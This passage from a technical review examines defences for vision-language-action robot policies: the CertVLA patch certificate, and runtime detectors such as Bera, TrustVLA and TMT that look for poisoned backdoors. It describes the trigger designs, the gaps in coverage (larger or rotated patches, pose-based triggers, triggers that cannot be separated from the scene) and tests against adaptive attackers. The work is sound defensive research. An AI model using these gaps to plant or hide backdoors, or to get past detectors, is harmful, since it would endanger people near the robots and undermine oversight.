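Real decisions aren't independent, because successive pictures look alike. Up to 99% of episodes could pass all 40 checks if the failures are concentrated in a few episodes, but only 60% would if no two failures occur in the same episode. The pass rate for single pictures therefore doesn't determine the pass rate for episodes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) dealt with the same problem in robots that plan with a language model, by calibrating on whole sequences of steps.

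CertVLA gives each episode a single score:

S = max over pictures ( min over first masks ( max over second masks z ) )

On each picture, a first mask's value is its largest disagreement under any second mask. The picture's value is the smallest of these, and the episode's score is the largest value among its pictures. Suppose an episode has two pictures and there are two first masks, with values of 1.4 and 0.8 on the first picture and 0.9 and 2.1 on the second. The pictures' values are then 0.8 and 0.9, so the episode scores 0.9 and passes if τ is at least 0.9.

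To set τ, Lu, Peng and colleagues score a separate group of n clean episodes, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, this is the 95th score. A new clean episode from the same conditions as the calibration episodes then passes with at least 95% probability. The main experiments use α = 0.5, which guarantees only that at least half of clean episodes pass. Lowering α would let more clean episodes pass, but would also raise τ and allow larger deviations under attack.

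### What the proof covers

The robot executes a movement predicted from an image with one mask, and that image may still show the patch. But one of the second masks covers the patch completely, so the image with both masks is the same as it would be without the attack. The attacker therefore cannot affect the movement predicted from the two-mask image, and the check has established that the executed movement is close to that prediction.

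Under the first theorem, a certified movement for a single picture lies within the tolerance τ·Q of an attack-free prediction. The second theorem extends this to a whole episode in which every picture passes, even if the patch moves between pictures. Both hold for any patch content, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Neither theorem guarantees that the robot completes its task. The attack-free prediction comes from an image with two blanked regions, so it may be a poor movement. Small permitted deviations can also add up over many chunks if the policy doesn't correct them. Because d is an average, it can understate an important error. If the gripper command is completely wrong throughout a chunk but the other six numbers are perfect, d is 1/7 (about 0.14).

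Task success follows under a further condition, which Lu, Peng and colleagues call dual-mask rollout correctness. The robot must succeed in every episode where each movement stays within the tolerance of some attack-free two-mask prediction. PatchCleanser's corresponding condition is easy to check because it involves a finite number of mask pairs on one labelled image. The robot version covers an unlimited number of possible episodes, so experiments can find counterexamples but can't confirm it.

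An earlier paper, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), certifies the outcome of an episode more directly than CertVLA. It adds random noise to everything an agent observes and proves that the agent's total reward stays above a certain level. The proof holds even if an attack changes individual actions, whereas CertVLA withdraws its certificate after one failed check.

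CertVLA's certified rate also means something different from PatchCleanser's. Xiang and colleagues compute PatchCleanser's rate from clean images, so 62.1% is a lower limit on accuracy for those test images under any permitted attack. CertVLA decides during the attack whether to certify an episode, so its rates apply only to the attacks in the experiment. Another patch might make many more checks fail, because a clean picture needs only one first mask to pass and the attacker may put the patch where a different mask has to hide it.

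### Success under attack

Lu, Peng and colleagues tested CertVLA in LIBERO against UPA-RFAS and the patches of Wang and colleagues. They also tested it against Tex3D, which puts an optimised texture on an object's surface. An episode counts as a certified success if the robot completes the task and every picture passes.

| Average over four suites | Success, patches | Certified success, patches | Success, textures | Certified success, textures |
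|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The main results include neither clean success rates nor undefended policies in the simulator, so it's hard to tell how much the defence contributed. There is a fairly strong case that it helped OpenVLA-OFT, because Lu, Yu and colleagues had reduced that policy's success to between 6% and 62% with UPA-RFAS, depending on the setup. The benefit for π0 is doubtful, because π0 completed 83.5% or 86% of episodes under UPA-RFAS without any defence. The test did not include the DRIFT patch, which does defeat π0. OpenVLA's 94% is well above the 76.5% that the original policy achieves without an attack, so the extra fine-tuning must have improved it in other ways too.

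Some results were also weaker than the averages. On the Spatial suite, π0 completed 82% of episodes with patches but only 36% with a certificate. Under the texture attack, OpenVLA-OFT completed 40% of Long episodes.

OpenVLA-OFT's certified rate is surprisingly high. With α = 0.5, τ is close to the median score of the clean calibration episodes, so about half of similar episodes should pass. Yet 94% of the attacked episodes both passed and succeeded, and there is no obvious reason for an attack to make masked predictions agree more. The threshold was looser in practice than its setting suggests, perhaps because the calibration episodes were few or differed from the test episodes.

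On a real Piper arm, π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in 90% of trials without a patch and 40% with one. CertVLA raised success under the patch to 60%, and half of those successes had a certificate. With ten trials per condition, that gain is only two successes. If the defence had no effect, a gain at least this large would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

### Patches that do not fit the square

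The proof depends on the assumed patch size, and much of the sensitivity analysis assumes a patch 38 pixels wide (P = 38), or about 2.9% of a 224 by 224 image. Patches this small can be dangerous, since Han and colleagues found that their white-box patch made OpenVLA fail 77% of episodes when it covered only 2% of the image. But the usual patch in this field, including Xu and colleagues', is 50 pixels wide, so a proof for P = 38 doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover a 38-pixel patch turned by 45 degrees, which needs an upright square 54 pixels wide.

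A patch's apparent size is especially hard to limit for a wrist camera. The patch appears twice as wide when the gripper halves its distance to it, so it may fit the square at the start of an episode and exceed it just before the grasp. CertVLA does not test for this, so every check could pass even though the proof no longer applies.

A larger P requires larger masks or more of them. With 25 masks and P = 38, each mask is 75 pixels wide and hides 11% of the image, so two can hide 22%. With 64 masks, each could be 61 pixels wide and hide about 7%. In the experiments, larger masks lowered both ordinary and certified success, and OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive to them than π0. Masking is least suitable when the patch lies under the object the robot needs, as in the OAPA attack, because a mask that hides the patch also hides the object.

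A second patch would invalidate the proof unless the defence used combinations of masks. Xiang and colleagues tested such combinations for classifiers on 500 ImageNet images. They certified 63.2% of them against one patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

Policies with two cameras raise a similar problem even with one patch, since it can appear in a different place in each image. If each image needs 25 masks, covering every combination takes 625 joint masks and about 390,000 pairs of first and second masks. Lu, Peng and colleagues allow a patch in either view, but their formal proof describes a single region, and they don't explain in the main text how the masks for the two cameras work together.

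The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the whole image. Tai cites earlier work in which a faint full-image perturbation of up to 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate from 95% to under 5%. The proof doesn't cover spotlights, altered instructions or a backdoor triggered by the arm's starting pose either. It would cover a small trigger object, because it doesn't depend on what the region contains, but the experiments didn't include backdoors.

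### The time between pictures

With 64 masks, CertVLA runs the policy at least 66 times for each certified picture: once without a mask, once with the first mask and 64 times with a second mask added. If many first masks fail late in their checks, the total can approach 4,161. At OpenVLA's 0.33 seconds per action, 66 runs in sequence would take 22 seconds, so an episode of 320 actions would take about two hours.

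Running the masked images in parallel would take less time but require more hardware. Policies that predict chunks of actions also need fewer decisions, but π0's faster robots take a new picture every half-second, which leaves less than 8 milliseconds for each of 66 sequential runs. Longer chunks would leave more time but also allow more drift.

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image in its most accurate setting, which certified 62.2% of images, and 79 milliseconds in a faster setting that certified 44.3%. *CertMask*, a 2026 defence for classifiers, needs only one round of masks, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than the square of that number. CertVLA relies on the second round to compare movements, so a one-round version for robots would need a different proof.

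## Detecting patches and backdoors while the robot runs

CertVLA runs the policy at least 66 times before it certifies a movement. A run-time detector doesn't provide a proof as CertVLA does, but it usually needs much less computation, because it takes a few measurements as the policy runs and intervenes only when they look abnormal.

Researchers published four runtime detectors for VLA policies in 2026, one for patches and three for backdoors. The patch detector, by Wang, Xu and Li, compares where the arm appears in the camera image with where the joint readings place it. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bera, which repaints parts of the image that attract abnormal attention. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a small region whose removal makes the network's internal signals normal again. *TMT* describes a detector for tasks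 that its training data did not cover.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean data it needs | What it does after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check (Wang, Xu and Li) | Joint readings and image features | 1,000 frames per LIBERO suite, a 3D model of the arm and a calibrated camera | Hides suspicious parts of the image from the policy |
| Bera | Image features and attention | About a fifth of the user's successful episodes, plus images for training the repainting network | Repaints suspicious parts |
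| TrustVLA | Hidden states and attention | A small set of clean episodes | Repaints the trigger, or stops if it finds none |
| TMT | Inputs to the language model and their changes from layer to layer | Clean episodes from a few tasks | Raises an alarm only |

All four methods need access to the policy's internal values, so they don't suit a user who rents a closed model over the internet. The consistency check assumes the attacker has the public base policy but not the user's fine-tuned weights or task data. The backdoor detectors assume the attacker tampered with the policy or its training data before deployment, and the user doesn't know the trigger.

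### Checking the picture against the joints

Unlike an image classifier, a robot can check the picture against its joint sensors, which a patch can't affect. Software can use the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position to calculate which small squares of the image should contain the wrist and gripper.

The consistency check then estimates where the policy's vision encoder locates the robot. It uses clean frames to learn the typical features of squares that show the robot and squares that show the background. In a new image, each square k gets a weight w, which is larger the more its features resemble the robot rather than the background. The weights add up to 1. If d is the distance from a square to the nearest one where the arm should be, the disagreement is

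D = √( Σ w_k · d_k² )

D is zero when all the weight lies on the real arm. If 10% of the weight moves to a patch eight squares away, D is √(0.1 · 8²) ≈ 2.5 squares.

After an alarm, the defence uses gradients to find the squares outside the arm that contribute most to D. It blocks the encoder's attention to them one at a time, until D drops below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit on how much it may hide.

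Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold without using any attacks. They pasted random patches into clean images and allowed at most 5% of these to raise an alarm. On OpenVLA, the check detected 97.8% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean ones. On π0, it detected 93.8% and raised false alarms on 0.9%.

With the defence, OpenVLA completed 64% of Spatial episodes under VLA-Hijack, the patch attack on the policy's sense of its own arm. Without it, the policy completed none. The averages over the four suites, with 100 episodes each, are similar:

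| Average success in LIBERO | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| Second robot arm in the scene | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The defence restored most of the lost performance on both policies. Because it checks every picture, even a low false-alarm rate can lead to several false alarms per episode. These apparently did little harm, since the success rate without an attack stayed the same. Each alarm only hides a few squares of the picture; a robot that stopped at every alarm would need a much lower false-alarm rate. The tests did not include the DRIFT patch.

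The benefit of using joint readings is clearest with the second robot arm, which has no optimised pattern and so leaves little for a detector that looks for strange textures to find. Wang, Xu and Li compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the second arm, the consistency check scored 0.97 on OpenVLA and 0.95 on π0. The best of five image-only detectors scored 0.78 and 0.71, and the other four were mostly close to guessing.

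The consistency check had a smaller advantage on optimised patches. Deep kNN, the same image-only detector, measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. It scored at least 0.94 on OpenVLA and did slightly better than the consistency check on π0. Joint readings therefore help most when the misleading object looks natural.

The check also depends on an accurate camera position. When the researchers rotated the camera by 5 degrees without updating the calibration, the check distinguished the rotated views from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. Wang, Xu and Li present this as a useful way to detect a displaced camera, but an operator would still have to work out whether an alarm came from a knocked camera or an attack. Changes in lighting and background were less of a problem, and the AUROC for attacks stayed above 0.9 without new calibration. This doesn't show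 whether the original threshold would still produce few false alarms.

### Finding the trigger inside the network

A backdoor can work without disturbing how the policy perceives the robot's arm, so Bera and TrustVLA examine how the network responds to the rest of the scene. Both rely on the trigger occupying a small part of the image.

Li, Fu and colleagues found that images with and without the backdoor trigger produced similar attention in the vision encoder's early layers. In later layers, attention shifted from the task's objects to the trigger. The defense Bera selects image squares that receive unusually high attention in the later layers and whose features differ from those of clean episodes. A separate network then repaints these squares using the surrounding image, and the policy acts on the repaired image.

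The Bera paper tested its defense on OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robotic hands, in four real tasks such as grasping a can and lifting a cube. The backdoors made the robot perform a dangerous movement, such as hitting a teddy bear. The poisoning rate was 30%, much higher than in GoBA or BackdoorVLA. With a checkerboard trigger, Bera lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 5.0% on OpenVLA and from 93.3% to 8.3% on DexGraspVLA. Task success without the trigger fell by about two percentage points on each policy, which is within the margin of error for 120 trials. The paper reports no false-alarm rate.

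Comparison with clean features contributed more to the method's performance than attention did, although the title of their study emphasises attention. On DexGraspVLA, they scored each version by averaging its clean success rate and the share of attacks it stopped. The full method scored 87.5, compared with 78.8 without the attention step and 57.5 without the feature comparison.

TrustVLA measures how much evidence each image square seems to provide. At every layer, it passes the square's internal values through the part of the network that normally scores possible output tokens. If E is the sum of the exponentials of these scores and V is the number of tokens, the uncertainty is

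u = V / (E + 2V)

In a clean scene, u varies from square to square. Fu and colleagues found that a trigger makes it more uniform, and they suggest that the backdoor adds a similar signal everywhere. For example, if E equals V in one square and 4V in another, u is 0.33 in the first and 0.17 in the second. If a trigger multiplies E by ten in both squares, u falls to 0.08 and 0.02, so the gap shrinks from about 0.17 to 0.06.

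The alarm score combines this uniformity with the amount of evidence and an irregularity in the first layer. After an alarm, TrustVLA tries masking small regions that gain attention in the later layers. It accepts a region only if the region covers at most 16 of the 256 squares and masking it returns the score to normal. This test guards against repainting a bowl just because the policy is paying attention to it.

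In LIBERO, TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 episodes with a BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with an INFUSE trigger. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for each attack. The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate on triggered episodes from zero to 90.2% under BadVLA and 93.7% under INFUSE. It changed the success rate on clean episodes by no more than half a percentage point.

When Fu and colleagues gave the repainting step the trigger's true location, success under BadVLA rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from finding the wrong region, or only part of the right one. The defence also raised π0.5's success with the trigger present from almost zero to an average of 81%. The weakest result was 60.6% on the Long suite.

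Calibration needs little data, but too little causes false alarms. In a separate test on recorded measurements, the detector raised false alarms in 17% of cases when calibrated on five clean samples and in 2.5% when calibrated on 40. It caught every triggered case at both sample sizes.

### Backdoors that produce competent movements

BadVLA pushes the model's internal features for triggered inputs away from those for clean inputs, so a detector that looks for anomalies in those features can catch it relatively easily. GoBA is harder to detect because the robot still reaches, grasps and places normally, but with the wrong object. An unfamiliar but legitimate task can also look as unusual as an attack.

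*TMT* tests detectors under these conditions. Its detector learns from clean episodes of three tasks in the Long suite and then monitors OpenVLA-OFT on other tasks. One part learns what the language model's inputs normally look like, given their average at the previous query (one run of the policy, which produces one action chunk). Another part predicts how the internal values should change between two neighbouring layers. A large deviation in either part raises an alarm.

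The study also tests its own adaptation of TrustVLA and adds another backdoor, DropVLA. DropVLA makes the gripper open when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image. Each cell gives the share of triggered episodes detected, followed by the share of clean episodes that caused a false alarm.

| Detected / false alarms | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
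| TMT, familiar tasks | 100% / 1.6% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.3% |
| TMT, new tasks | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA, familiar tasks | 100% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 10.0% / 21.9% |
| TrustVLA, new tasks | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

TrustVLA again detected every BadVLA episode but did worse than chance on GoBA, raising more alarms in clean episodes than in triggered ones. This happened on familiar tasks too, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain it. The internal pattern that Fu and colleagues found in BadVLA and INFUSE may not occur in all visual backdoors. However, developers of a competing method ran this comparison and may not have tuned TrustVLA as well as its own developers would have. DropVLA relies partly on text, which is outside TrustVLA's stated scope.

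TMT's figures for new tasks also depend on the detector having already flagged a triggered episode on a familiar task and used it to choose the pair of layers to monitor. The results therefore don't show how well TMT would catch a backdoor that first appears during a new task.

None of the four detectors uses any history beyond the previous query's inputs. Including those inputs raised GoBA detection on familiar tasks from 89.8% to 95.4% and cut false alarms from 1.6% to 0.6%. On new tasks, the part of TMT that uses this history detected only 0.6% of GoBA episodes on its own, and almost all the detections came from the changes between layers. History is useful when the detector can predict what normally comes next, which is harder on a new task.

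On a real WidowX arm controlled by π0.5, TMT detected every GoBA episode in two new tasks without a false alarm. So did RND, a simpler anomaly detector that used only the robot's state. In the simulated tests on new tasks, RND had detected only 0.6% of GoBA episodes and raised false alarms in 37.4% of clean ones. The real tasks were therefore probably easier, perhaps because the triggered movements differed more clearly from the normal ones.

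### From alarm to recovery

An alarm is most useful before the robot has moved far, because recovery becomes less likely as an attack continues. On new tasks, TMT detected BadVLA at the first triggered query and GoBA after an average of 0.3 queries, but detecting DropVLA took an average of 5.7. If each query produces eight actions, as is usual for OpenVLA-OFT, the DropVLA delay is more than two seconds, and the gripper may already have dropped its object by then. These averages exclude episodes that TMT missed.

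In clean episodes, TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds of computing time per query to the policy's own 105 to 115 or so. In triggered episodes, the average added time rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds, although TrustVLA searched for the trigger in only 3% to 7.5% of queries. If those searches account for all of the increase, each took roughly 0.4 seconds, long enough to interrupt a moving arm.

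TMT's input check takes about 3 milliseconds, but the study gives no time for the other part. Wang, Xu and Li call their consistency check lightweight without giving timings, and Li, Fu and colleagues don't report Bera's delay. Both methods do extra work when they find something suspicious, since the consistency check computes gradients for 16 noisy copies of the image and Bera repaints the image.

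Three of the defences let the robot continue with its task, and their developers tested this on real arms:

| Real-robot test | Success without the attack | Success under attack | Success under attack with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check, OpenVLA, duck into bowl | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| TrustVLA, π0.5, strawberries into bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| TrustVLA, π0.5, stacking blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
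| Bera, DexGraspVLA, four tasks | 105 of 120 | at most 8 of 120 | 89 of 120 |

The improvements are far too large to be due to chance. The consistency check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials. In the strawberry task, some of the remaining failures came from the poisoning itself, because a clean policy had succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. With Bera, DexGraspVLA carried out the dangerous movement in about 8% of triggered trials and completed the user's task in 74%. In the rest it did neither, so stopping an attack does not always let the robot complete its task.

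TMT only raises an alarm, but its developers also propose a way to repair the policy afterwards. They run a frozen copy of the backdoored policy in a clean scene and carry out the same actions in a matching scene that contains the trigger. They then train a second copy to produce those actions in both scenes. On the Long suite, success with the trigger rose from below 1% to 92–96% for the three backdoors, and success without it changed by at most 2.2 points. The repair requires someone to identify and recreate the trigger, which a TMT alarm doesn't reveal.

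### Attackers who know about the detector

Wang, Xu and Li tested an attacker with full knowledge of their consistency check. The attacker's patches either caused damage and were detected, or escaped detection and did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only variants of UADA against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. A different attack might not depend so heavily on disturbing the robot's features.

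Fu and colleagues ran a smaller test on two versions of BadVLA trained to make triggered scenes look normal to TrustVLA. TrustVLA still flagged all 50 triggered episodes for each version. They call this a diagnostic and do not claim that TrustVLA withstands attackers who adapt to it. The studies of Bera and TMT report no such test, so the detection rates for Bera and TMT apply only to attackers who ignored the defence.

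### Triggers that cannot be cut out

A detector can miss some attacks even if the attacker knows nothing about it. Wang, Xu and Li say that their check can miss a patch that disrupts the policy's perception of an object but not of the robot. A backdoor triggered by the arm's starting pose would probably also escape detection, because the joint readings are genuine and agree with the picture. None of the four studies tested this kind of backdoor.

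Bera and TrustVLA work less well when the trigger can't be separated from the scene. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap, which fitted naturally among the objects on the table, than against a checkerboard or a circular block. According to Fu and colleagues, triggers are harder for TrustVLA to handle when they change the whole image, like a colour filter, or are part of an object the robot needs. Repainting such a trigger would remove most of the scene or the object itself.

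TrustVLA should stop the robot in these cases instead of attempting a repair, but Fu and colleagues report no experiments with such triggers. Stopping may prevent a collision, but it also lets an attacker succeed if their only goal is to freeze the robot.
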